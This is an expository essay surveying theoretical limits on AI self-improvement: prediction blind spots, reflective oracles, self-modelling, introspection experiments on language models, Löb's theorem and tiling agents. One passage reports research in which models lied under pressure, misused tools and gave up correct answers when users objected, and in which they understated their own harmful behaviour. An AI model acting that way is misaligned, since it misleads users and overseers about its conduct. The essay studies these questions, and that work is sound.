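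This limit is weaker than it sounds. The mathematical recipe for such a predictor is known except for the value of h. The lack of a proof would stop only a designer who insisted on one, and engineers already develop neural networks largely by training and testing them. The property is also far stronger than anyone needs, because it covers sequences that no real machine could generate.

### Whether the blind spot is a ceiling

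Legg also shows that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. So only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor.

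The short predictor is useless in practice, since after 100 bits it would need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. Real predictors are limited by computing time. Legg notes that a similar theorem holds for measures that include time, so a predictor that can handle everything up to some amount of computation must itself use about that much. This limit rises as the predictor gets more computing power.

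A predictor can also cover known blind spots with little added loss. For example, a program can average the forecasts of 1,000 predictors, starting with equal weights and giving more weight to those that do well. A forecast's logarithmic loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg presents a theorem showing that the program's total loss exceeds that of the best of the 1,000 predictors by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the sequence. The combined program has a blind spot too, but a later program can cover it. Every computable sequence has some predictor that learns it.

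How common blind spots are depends on how one measures them. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* proves that any forecasting rule is miscalibrated on "typical" sequences, in the topological sense of the word. Yet a forecaster who starts with a probability for every possible sequence, and updates it correctly, must give the miscalibrated ones a total probability of zero. The topological sense is a poor guide to how often forecasters fail in practice. For example, if a forecaster always says 50 per cent, Belot's theorem implies that the share of heads in a typical sequence of coin tosses does not settle at one half.

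Zhu and Kinzel, in *Anti-Predictable Sequences*, point out that whenever a predictor does better than chance on one sequence, it does worse than chance by the same margin on another that is no more complicated. They infer that good predictors rely on assumptions about the problems they will face. Such assumptions can be reasonable. A predictor will be wrong every time only if something in its environment tracks its guesses and does the opposite. Weather, proteins and prime numbers don't do this, though an intelligent opponent might.

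### Rivals of equal ability

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. They can't both predict each other correctly, because the first would then choose the same as the second while the second chose the opposite of the first. If each tries to predict the other by running its program, neither ever finishes.

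The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in the 1960s that nobody could predict a person who was determined to do the opposite of any prediction. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a reply, objects that the argument assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The avoider has to work out the prediction, and the predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, so the more one side calculates, the more the other has to. There may be no point at which both have done enough, and if only one side can finish, that side wins.

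In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard proved a version of this for programs that play the game repeatedly. If the evaders' computing time is limited, some predictor with more time can learn to predict all of them, and likewise some evader can learn to escape all predictors whose time is limited. Hibbard describes the contest as an arms race in computing resources, which a side always wins if it can simulate every possible opponent. Here a predictor's blind spot is a reason to acquire more computing power, but it does not establish where that has to stop.

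If the players are equal, the best each can do is to choose at random by tossing a fair coin. Each then wins half the time, and neither can gain by changing strategy. Even a more intelligent player would win only half the time against an opponent who tosses a fair coin.

### Randomised forecasts

Randomness can also protect a weather forecaster from an adversary who controls the rain. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected the result because it "cannot be true".

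Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could announce the true chance of rain each day, rounded to one of N values, so every rainmaker strategy has a good reply. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised forecasting strategy does well against all of them. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. For example, 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most 10 percentage points.

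This does not contradict Dawid's example, because Dawid's adversary sees each forecast before deciding whether it will rain. Hart's rainmaker may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not today's random choice. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 45 and 55 per cent, the rainmaker cannot make it rain on just the days when the forecast is 45. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) extends the result from calibration to any set of statistical tests given in advance, again provided that each forecast stays hidden until the outcome is known.

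Legg nevertheless says that randomising does not help against the opposite sequence. If p guesses at random, q can simulate p many times, estimate how likely p is to guess 0 or 1, and output the less likely one. Then p is right no more than about half the time. This is compatible with Foster and Vohra's theorem because Legg counts correct guesses, whereas calibration requires only that the stated probabilities match the frequencies. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the difference with rain that falls every other day. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated but misses an obvious pattern. Randomising can stop an adversary from making the forecasts systematically too high or too low, but it does not help the forecaster predict the adversary's next move.

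### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents of equal power can hold correct beliefs about one another if the beliefs are probabilities and the agents share an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. An agent can ask the oracle whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number, and the program may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly equal to that number, the oracle may answer at random.

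This avoids the paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are allowed. Two agents that use such an oracle to play matching pennies will each choose heads with probability one half. More generally, agents that use it to choose their best action always end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

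*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) extends this to agents that learn about each other. The grain of truth problem is to find a set of hypotheses broad enough to include the other players' actual strategies when those players are reasoning about the same set. With reflective oracles, each agent can give some probability to the truth even when the others are equally powerful. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the approach to a very wide class of games and to an agent's predictions of its own behaviour.

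No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle for every question. But according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can produce successive approximations that converge on the right answers without ever indicating how close they are. Fallenstein and colleagues show that any method for finding Nash equilibria will also answer suitable finite sets of these questions. So the diagonal argument rules out certainty about an equal who wants to be unpredictable, but not accurate probabilities.

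### The conjecture that mutual prediction caps intelligence

Some people conjecture that limits on prediction cap intelligence well below the level allowed by physical limits such as Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. An agent's future depends on its own later decisions, which it may be unable to predict fully, and on other agents that are trying to predict it. According to this argument, its forecasts can therefore reach only a certain precision, however intelligent it becomes.

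Nobody has calculated such a limit, so there is no figure to compare with the physical ones. The results above also give little reason to expect a general cap. In matching pennies, a player may be unable to beat an equal more than half the time, but this is true of equals at every level. Two copies of AlphaZero would score evenly against each other on average whether they had trained for an hour or a month, yet the copies trained for a month would be much stronger players. An agent with far more computing power than its rivals might also be able to predict them.

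In many situations, agents also have no reason to be unpredictable. Two drivers approaching each other both want to know which side of the road the other will take, and each does better by being easy to predict. In mathematics or engineering there may be no opponent at all, as when an AI designs a faster chip.

The conjecture is more plausible as a claim about power. If many systems of similar ability had conflicting aims, each might struggle to predict the others, and so to carry out a long plan against their resistance. That could limit how much any one of them could control events, even as they all became more intelligent.

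## The view that a mind cannot fully model itself

Engineers usually find out how a machine works before they try to improve it. If an AI must do the same before it can improve itself, it needs a self-model, a representation inside the system of how the system works or will behave. A complete self-model would have to represent everything in the system, including itself. It would therefore contain a model of the self-model, which would contain a model of that model, and so on without end.

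Yampolskiy argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves nowhere to record what it learns from the model. Adding memory does not help, because anything the system can write to becomes part of the system, so the model must cover that too.

Whether a mind's inability to fully model itself is an obstacle depends on what the self-model has to do. A program can hold a complete description of its own design, but it cannot, in general, predict its own decisions faster than it makes them, and it cannot keep a complete, current record of its physical state. Someone who wants to redesign a machine needs the description far more often than the prediction or the record.

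### Holding one's own description

By Kleene's recursion theorem, any program can obtain its own complete text. Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes in detail, avoids the regress in a similar way. One part of the machine builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller operates both. The blueprint describes these three parts but not itself. When the machine reproduces, the controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint and the builder make the three parts, then attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The offspring is complete because the machine uses the blueprint both as instructions and as something to copy.

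A description of this kind can take up very little memory. A one-megabyte program text occupies about one part in 16,000 of the memory of a computer with 16 gigabytes. It is even easier for ordinary software to read its own source code from a disk.

A program that has its own source code may still be unable to predict everything it will do. It can simulate itself for a fixed number of steps to learn something about its behaviour, but it may have to run the simulation to the end to learn what it will eventually decide.

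### Predicting one's own decisions

Scriven's point about a person determined to do the opposite of any prediction also applies to self-prediction. If an agent could run a program that always predicted its next decision in time, the agent could do the opposite and make the prediction false. So an agent cannot always know its decisions before it makes them.

This proof assumes that the prediction arrives before the decision and that the agent acts against it, which most agents have no reason to do. Someone who predicts that they will take an umbrella can read the prediction and still take one. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) points to adaptive control theory, a branch of engineering, as proof that a forecast can allow for its own effects.

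Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses a diagonal argument to explain why people do not know what they will decide until they have decided. Lloyd considers "deciders", programs that answer yes-or-no problems. Without a time limit, the halting problem already implies that no program can predict every decider, so Lloyd adds a deadline of T steps and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. Anyone can then predict a decider by running it until the deadline, but there may be a quicker way.

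Suppose a program could predict, within T steps, how any decider that finishes within T steps will answer any problem. If we number these deciders, we can build a new one that takes a number k, predicts how decider k answers problem k, and gives the opposite answer. Ignoring the reversal, which takes almost no time, the new decider also finishes within T steps, so it has its own number, g. On problem g, it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any method that correctly predicts all these deciders must therefore sometimes take more than T steps, though roughly T² steps are enough.

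Lloyd assumes that a Turing machine or quantum computer can simulate the physical process of deciding, which is true of the known laws of physics. The theorem is also a worst-case result, because it concerns a method that is right about every decider. Lloyd concludes that anyone who wants to know a decision must do at least as much computing as the decider. The proof does not support this for decisions in general, and Lloyd gives a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd would study the menu at length but always order the same dish, and Lloyd's wife knew in advance what it would be.

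A program can sometimes find a shortcut that predicts its own decision. For example, a program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, one at a time, to decide whether the total is even. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total, 500,000,500,000, in three operations, and it is even. A program that discovers the formula can predict its decision far faster than it could reach it by the old method. It can then improve itself by adopting the formula as its new method. Lloyd's theorem implies that such shortcuts cannot exist for every decision. But where no shortcut exists, the program is already as fast as it can be on that problem, so its inability to predict the decision sooner is not an additional limitation.

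### Recording one's own physical state

A program's text can stay the same while it runs, but its memory contents keep changing. Yampolskiy's memory argument is correct about a model that must cover all of these contents. A system with 15 bits of memory has 32,768 possible states. If it uses 10 of those bits to record which state it is in, the record can take only 1,024 values, so on average 32 states share each value.

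Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it develops deterministically or at random. For classical systems, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes this to a part having fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole. The theorem assumes that the system contains something besides the observer.

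Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a diagonal argument to reach a similar conclusion about an observer's own state. If an observer can check some yes-or-no property of itself without error, it cannot check without error whether it has that ability. The proof requires an observer that can swap the meanings of its "yes" and "no". It does not rule out that the observer is right about many properties with high probability, or that a second observer can confirm this from outside.

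A computer program can create a second observer by copying itself. It can then pause the copy, save the copy's entire memory to a disk, and study the record for as long as necessary. Yampolskiy would correctly object that the disk is now part of the system, but the program is studying how the copy works, and the copy does not include the disk.

Wolpert's theorems need even fewer assumptions. An "inference device" is anything that takes a question and gives a yes-or-no answer, whether by observing, predicting, remembering or controlling. Formally, it is a pair of functions of the whole history of the universe, one giving the device's setup, including the question, and the other giving its answer. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer about whether it has that value. The definition is generous because it counts even answers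 that are right by accident.

Every device has something it cannot infer. Suppose a device is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. Wolpert shows that this limit holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. It requires only that the device is part of the universe it answers questions about and that its answers must be guaranteed to be correct.

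A second theorem shows that two devices cannot both infer each other if each can be set up independently of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob is not thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right. This is matching pennies again, and it has the same limited significance. Neither theorem prevents a device from correctly answering questions about its speed, its errors or the likely effect of a larger memory, which are the questions a designer would ask.

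### The cost of an approximate self-model

Designers usually work with models that leave things out. The following calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how the regress behaves when a self-model is approximate. Let B be the size of the system apart from its self-model, and M the size of the self-model. If the self-model takes up a fraction f of the whole system, itself included, then

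M = f(B + M), and therefore M = fB / (1 − f).

If f is 0.1, the self-model is about 11 per cent of the size of the rest of the system. At 0.5 it is as large as the rest, at 0.9 it is nine times as large, and at 0.99 it is 99 times as large. Its size grows without bound as f approaches 1. When f equals 1, there is no solution unless B, the size of the rest of the system, is zero. This is Yampolskiy's argument that a complete model would leave no room for anything else.

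The regress is still endless when f is 0.1, but its total size is small. The model of the rest takes 0.1B, the model of that model takes 0.01B, the next takes 0.001B, and the whole series adds up to 0.111...B. Similarly, a ten-metre map of a town, laid out in the town square at a scale of 1 to 100, must show itself as a ten-centimetre map, with a one-millimetre map inside that. The next map would be a hundredth of a millimetre across, and the mapmaker can leave it out without misleading anyone.

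Nobody has measured f for an AI system, and it would vary with what the self-model is used for. Predicting which school subjects a language model is bad at takes a much smaller model than predicting every word it will write. The formula also covers only storage, not the time needed to build and consult the self-model. And it treats f as fixed, although a more complex system might need a self-model that is larger relative to its own size.

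### Whether understanding falls behind complexity

Yampolskiy separately raises the possibility that a mind cannot fully model itself. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and an AI capable of improving itself might also be too complex to understand itself. Even a system that began with a full understanding of itself might lose it if each increase in complexity took exponentially more intelligence to understand. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

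The squirrel example is weak evidence, because a squirrel cannot understand a worm's brain or a bicycle either. Its difficulty has little to do with self-reference. People are a better example. Yampolskiy points out that they can read their own DNA but do not understand how it produces intelligence. He suggests the exponential increase in difficulty only as a possibility and does not derive it.

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a brain can never explain its own workings in full detail. He regarded explanation as a form of classification, and argued that anything that classifies objects must have a more complex structure than the objects do. A brain would therefore have to be more complex than itself to explain itself fully.

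Hayek's premise is plausible for a device that needs a separate response to every possible state of an object. But many explanations use one rule to cover many cases. An engineer can explain a chip with a billion identical memory cells by drawing one cell and describing how the cells connect. Hayek accepted that a brain might understand the general principle on which brains work, and denied only that it could follow every detail. A general principle is often enough to suggest an improvement.

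The obstacle is more serious for systems whose parts all affect one another, since a designer cannot then study one part at a time. Large neural networks may be like this. They contain billions of numerical weights set by a training process, and nobody can explain what most of them do. Yet the training process is simple enough for people to understand, and changing it is one of the main ways they produce better networks. A system that did not understand its own weights could do the same, but it would have to rely more on testing and would know less about how its successor might behave.

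### Whether improvement needs a self-model

Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) conjecture that self-improvement has an "introspection threshold", a level of self-modelling below which errors accumulate and performance stalls or declines, and above which each round of improvement can bring real gains. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operation. Their model program obtains its own text, simulates it for up to T steps, evaluates the result, changes the text accordingly, and passes control to the changed program.

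It has been proved that a self-modifying program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program. In the proof, the program works through every possible text in order of length and accepts each change whether or not it helps. Reaching a particular text of 1,000 bits could take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. The theorem therefore shows that the program can revise every part of itself, but it gives no reason to expect the program to find improvements.

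The theorem closest to their conjecture supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a finite system can rewrite any part of itself in any way, computes each change itself, and receives no copy of its own code from outside. Then it must contain an encoded description of its whole working part, and machinery to decode it. The possible rewrites include one that changes nothing, and to compute that one, the system must output its entire text. It cannot store a literal copy of that text, because no finite text contains all of itself as a smaller part. So it has to store an encoded description and expand it, as von Neumann's machine does.

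The proof is sound, but its assumptions are much stronger than self-improvement requires. A system can improve without being able to rewrite every part of itself in every possible way. It can also read its code from a disk. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system with outside access to its code needs no internal description, but they do not count its improvement as autonomous. The theorem also requires a system only to have its own text, which is much less than understanding how it behaves. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and selection, without any organism understanding its own design.

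Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence for a threshold that language models stop improving after a few rounds of revising their own answers without outside feedback. A lack of feedback would explain this at least as well as a lack of self-knowledge. Zhang and colleagues caution that their theorems do not guarantee rising performance and may not apply to language models, which they leave as an open question. They say current models have "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge.

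### What language models know about themselves

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can describe a thought process convincingly whether or not the description is accurate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested such reports in Anthropic's Claude models by altering their activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a passage in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control passage, which left a pattern that represented capitals. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought.

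When Lindsey injected the pattern into the right layer at the right strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both now more than a year old, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. They did this before the concept had affected anything they wrote, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, and that they may invent the other details in their reports.

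A question asked without explanation can miss most of the self-knowledge that a model has. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that when researchers asked a model only whether they had injected a concept, the probability of a yes was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When the prompt also explained how a model might be able to detect an injection, the probability of a yes after an injection rose to 39.9 per cent, while the rate of false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

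Other researchers look for "privileged access", meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. In the standard test, one model learns to predict its own behaviour, and a second model learns from the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first predicts better, it probably has privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence is mixed. In a test of this kind reported in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), neither of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models also estimate their own temperature setting, which controls how random their output is, no better than they estimate another model's.

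On the positive side, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. In an experiment described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), researchers trained two models to make choices by giving randomly selected weights to the features of each option, then asked them how much each feature counted. The models' reports correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Models without the training could not guess the weights. However, the training might have stored the preferences as facts that the models could recall without examining how they made a choice.

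In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader test on twelve model configurations from six laboratories, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations, then compared several ways of predicting the results.

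| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
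| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' self-reports seem to reflect a rough theory of how AI systems behave, with little information about how each model differs. Such differences did exist, since on some evaluations most of the reliable variation was specific to the model. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models. Models also reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

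Blandfort and Pawar also trained each model on records of its own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training. Self-reference causes a practical problem here because the same weights hold the self-model and produce the behaviour. Keeping the record in a separate file would avoid changing the weights.

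Such a record can be useful without any introspection. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured results from other situations, the models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19. An outside model given the same results reached 0.28. Human engineers have no introspective access to language models, yet they have made them far more capable by measuring what they do. An AI working on its successor can take the same measurements.

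## The view that a system cannot prove its successor trustworthy

An AI that only tests its successor can miss a rare fault. A proof that the successor will behave well would cover every case, which matters for a system that expects to rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite independently has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that the goals survive 100 rewrites is only about 37 per cent.

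Löb's theorem prevents a system from proving, in general, that a successor with the same axioms reasons correctly. The theorem doesn't limit how capable a successor the system can build, so it stops improvement only in a system that refuses to act without such a proof.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system of this kind. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary, possibly poor, method of acting in the world, and searches for proofs while it acts.

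1. The programmer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the costs and rewards of its actions, and whatever people know about its environment. They also define the machine's utility, the quantity it should maximise. The code can contain its own description without a regress, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. The machine runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives the shorter ones more time. These programs can only add axioms or apply rules of inference to earlier lines, so they cannot produce an invalid proof.
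3. The programs can also propose new code. The machine looks for a proof that switching to this code at a certain time would give higher expected utility than continuing with the present code.
4. If it finds one in time, it hands control to the new code, which may replace everything, including the search for proofs.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the search to find another. Keeping the present code means continuing the search, so the utility of keeping it already includes any better rewrite the search would find later. The theorem does not imply that the new code is the best possible, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also describe the world correctly. If they set a robot's fuel capacity too high, the robot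 might prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber concedes that even with unlimited computing power, the Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. In some artificial environments, it could never prove that any rewrite is useful. He argues that people cannot do much with an unprovable improvement either, but engineers who rely on tests routinely adopt unproved improvements. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs take too long to find. If a proof-writing program is 100 bits long, the initial search may take about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) times as long as that program would take alone. Yampolskiy therefore classes the Gödel machine as a brute-force method that is infeasible in practice.

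### A proof of Löb's theorem

In the derivation below, □P means "F proves P" and → means "implies". In this notation, the three conditions given earlier are that F proves □P whenever it proves P, that F proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), and that F proves □P → □□P.

Suppose that F proves □P → P. The aim is to show that F also proves P.

1. By Gödel's construction, there is a sentence S such that F proves S is equivalent to □S → P. Roughly, S is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then P".
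2. So F proves S → (□S → P).
3. By the first condition, F proves □(S → (□S → P)).
4. Using the second condition twice, F proves □S → (□□S → □P).
5. By the third condition, F proves □S → □□S.
6. From steps 4 and 5, F proves □S → □P.
7. F proves □P → P by supposition, so F proves □S → P.
8. By step 1, this is equivalent to S, so F proves S.
9. By the first condition, F proves □S.
10. From steps 7 and 9, F proves P.

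A system that proved □P → P for every P would therefore prove every statement, true or false.

Real machines can only search for proofs up to some length. For any fixed length k, F can prove "if P has a proof of length k or less, then P" by checking every possible proof up to that length, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k. A shorter argument that covers all lengths at once is limited by a bounded version of Löb's theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states this theorem for a statement P(k) that may depend on k. If F can prove, for all large k, that P(k) is true whenever P(k) has a proof of length k or less, then P(k) has such a proof for all large enough k.

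The bounded theorem can also help agents trust each other. Suppose two copies of a program play a game, and each cooperates if it finds a proof of length k or less that the other will cooperate. If such a proof exists, they find it and cooperate. This is the conditional that Löb's theorem requires, so for large enough k the proof exists and both cooperate.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked in 2013 what Löb's theorem implies for an agent that acts only on proof. Suppose such an agent operates a dam to prevent floods, and moves a gate only after proving in F that doing so is safe. It is considering whether to hand the dam over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.

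The agent cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, because the successor's actions depend on future rainfall and on reasoning the agent is too slow to follow. But it can prove that the successor will move a gate only after proving in F that the move is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must infer "this move is safe" from "F proves that this move is safe". By Löb's theorem, F can prove that step only for moves it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to check every possible move itself, and the successor would save it no work. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the agent as unable to form trust, meaning a formal proof that whatever its successors conclude will be true.

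The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let F₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let F₁ be F₀ plus every statement of the form "if F₀ proves P, then P", let F₂ add the same statements about F₁, and so on. An agent that uses F₁₀ can approve a successor that uses F₉, which can approve one that uses F₈. After ten generations the chain reaches F₀, which cannot approve a successor that relies on Peano arithmetic. (Alexander's theorem describes a similar descent with ordinal numbers.)

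The later agents need not be less capable in practice. Peano arithmetic is enough for most of the mathematics engineers use. The last agent in the chain cannot approve a successor like itself, but it might run on far better hardware than the first.

An agent faces this obstacle even if it leaves itself unchanged. Tomorrow it will act on proofs it has not yet found, and it cannot prove in general that the conclusions of those proofs will be true.

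The Gödel machine has the same difficulty. Schmidhuber suggests that it might easily prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of its proof search. A faster search is useful largely because the machine will find later rewrites sooner. To prove this benefit, it may have to prove that those rewrites will be good, but it can establish only that it will have proved them good. Schmidhuber considers it a strength of the design that the proof for one rewrite also covers all the rewrites that follow from it, but this also makes the proof harder to find.

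### The procrastination paradox

One repair is to let the agent assume that whatever its later versions prove is true. If they all use the same ordinary formal system, this assumption makes the system inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. One can try to avoid the inconsistency by using an endless series of systems, each of which trusts the next, but Yudkowsky showed in 2013 how this can fail.

Suppose an agent must press a button but can do so on any day. Each day it waits if it can prove that a later version of itself will press the button, and otherwise presses it. On Monday the agent reasons that Tuesday's version will act only if it has proved that its action leads to someone pressing the button. Tuesday's version will have such an action available, since it can press the button itself. The agent trusts that whatever Tuesday's version proves is true, so it concludes that it can safely wait.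 Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, and nobody ever presses the button.

Every version has proved that a later one will press the button, but none ever does. The systems are therefore unsound, though they can still be consistent, because no finite number of days without a press contradicts "a later version will press it".

The chain of ever weaker systems avoids this problem, as does a deadline. If the agent starts with F₁₀ and moves down one system a day, the version that reaches F₀ cannot rely on a later version, so it has to press the button itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proposes a related compromise, in which a system needs only approximate trust in its successor over a fixed number of steps, but the agent has no guarantee about anything after that.

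### Vingean reflection

The agent at the dam would not need to trust its successor's reasoning if it could predict and check every move. But the successor is supposed to be better at choosing moves, and an agent that could predict all its choices would already choose equally well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff based a principle on this argument and named it the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states it as a requirement that any theory of trust allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The agent has to rely on more abstract facts about the successor, as a chess novice can be confident that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves.

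In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. They reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proof, but studied formal proof because they considered it the best available model of abstract reasoning. Vingean reflection is therefore more a test of proposed solutions than a solution itself, and it rules out any that require the agent to foresee every action.

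### Probabilistic reflection

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed in 2013 that a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In their scheme, if the system gives P a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that its probability for P lies strictly between a and b. It can therefore know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not always exactly.

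This small uncertainty prevents a contradiction. Let S be the sentence "this system gives S a probability below one half". If the system gave S a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that the probability was below one half, and therefore certain of S, so it would have to give S a probability of 1. If it gave S a probability of 0.6, it would be certain that S was false and would have to give it a probability of 0. The only remaining value is 0.5, and the system cannot tell whether its probability for S is exactly one half or very slightly less.

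Christiano and the others proved that such probabilities exist, but no program can compute them. Fallenstein later found that an agent using the scheme can still procrastinate forever. Using probabilities therefore removes the contradiction but does not ensure that the agent's trust in its later versions is justified.

### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published an algorithm for a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove or refute them. For example, it might give a 10 per cent chance to the claim that a remote digit of π is 7, until it has time to calculate the digit.

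The method treats probabilities as prices in a market where imaginary traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. Each trader follows a strategy that a program can carry out quickly. Each day the inductor sets prices so that, over time, no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski and colleagues compare this with the usual standard of rationality, that no bookmaker should be able to offer you a set of bets that you would accept and be certain to lose money on. A logical inductor only has to avoid such bets when they are easy to find.

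A logical inductor also trusts its later self. It gives P a probability of about 90 per cent or more, on the condition that it will give P a probability above 90 per cent on some later day. It therefore relies on its later probabilities without knowing what they will be, as the Vingean principle requires. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the property concerns probabilities rather than proofs, and holds only approximately and in the long run.

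The guarantee sets no useful limit on how long the errors take to become small. Demski and colleagues note that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and the method is far too slow for practical use. Logical induction is also a theory of what to believe, but an agent that rewrites itself has to decide what to do. Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* mentions only a limited result about trust between successive versions of an agent that uses logical induction to make decisions.

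### Tiling agents in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called an agent that builds successors of the same kind a tiling agent, because it repeats its own design as tiles repeat a pattern. Demski and colleagues say that a property tiles if an agent with that property has no reason to remove it from later versions of itself. They build on a remark by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximise expected utility and use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

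One of their theorems concerns an agent that chooses its entire plan at once. If its success depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any plan that includes self-modification leads to the same behaviour as some plan without it, so the two have equal utility. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance leaves nothing for its later self to decide.

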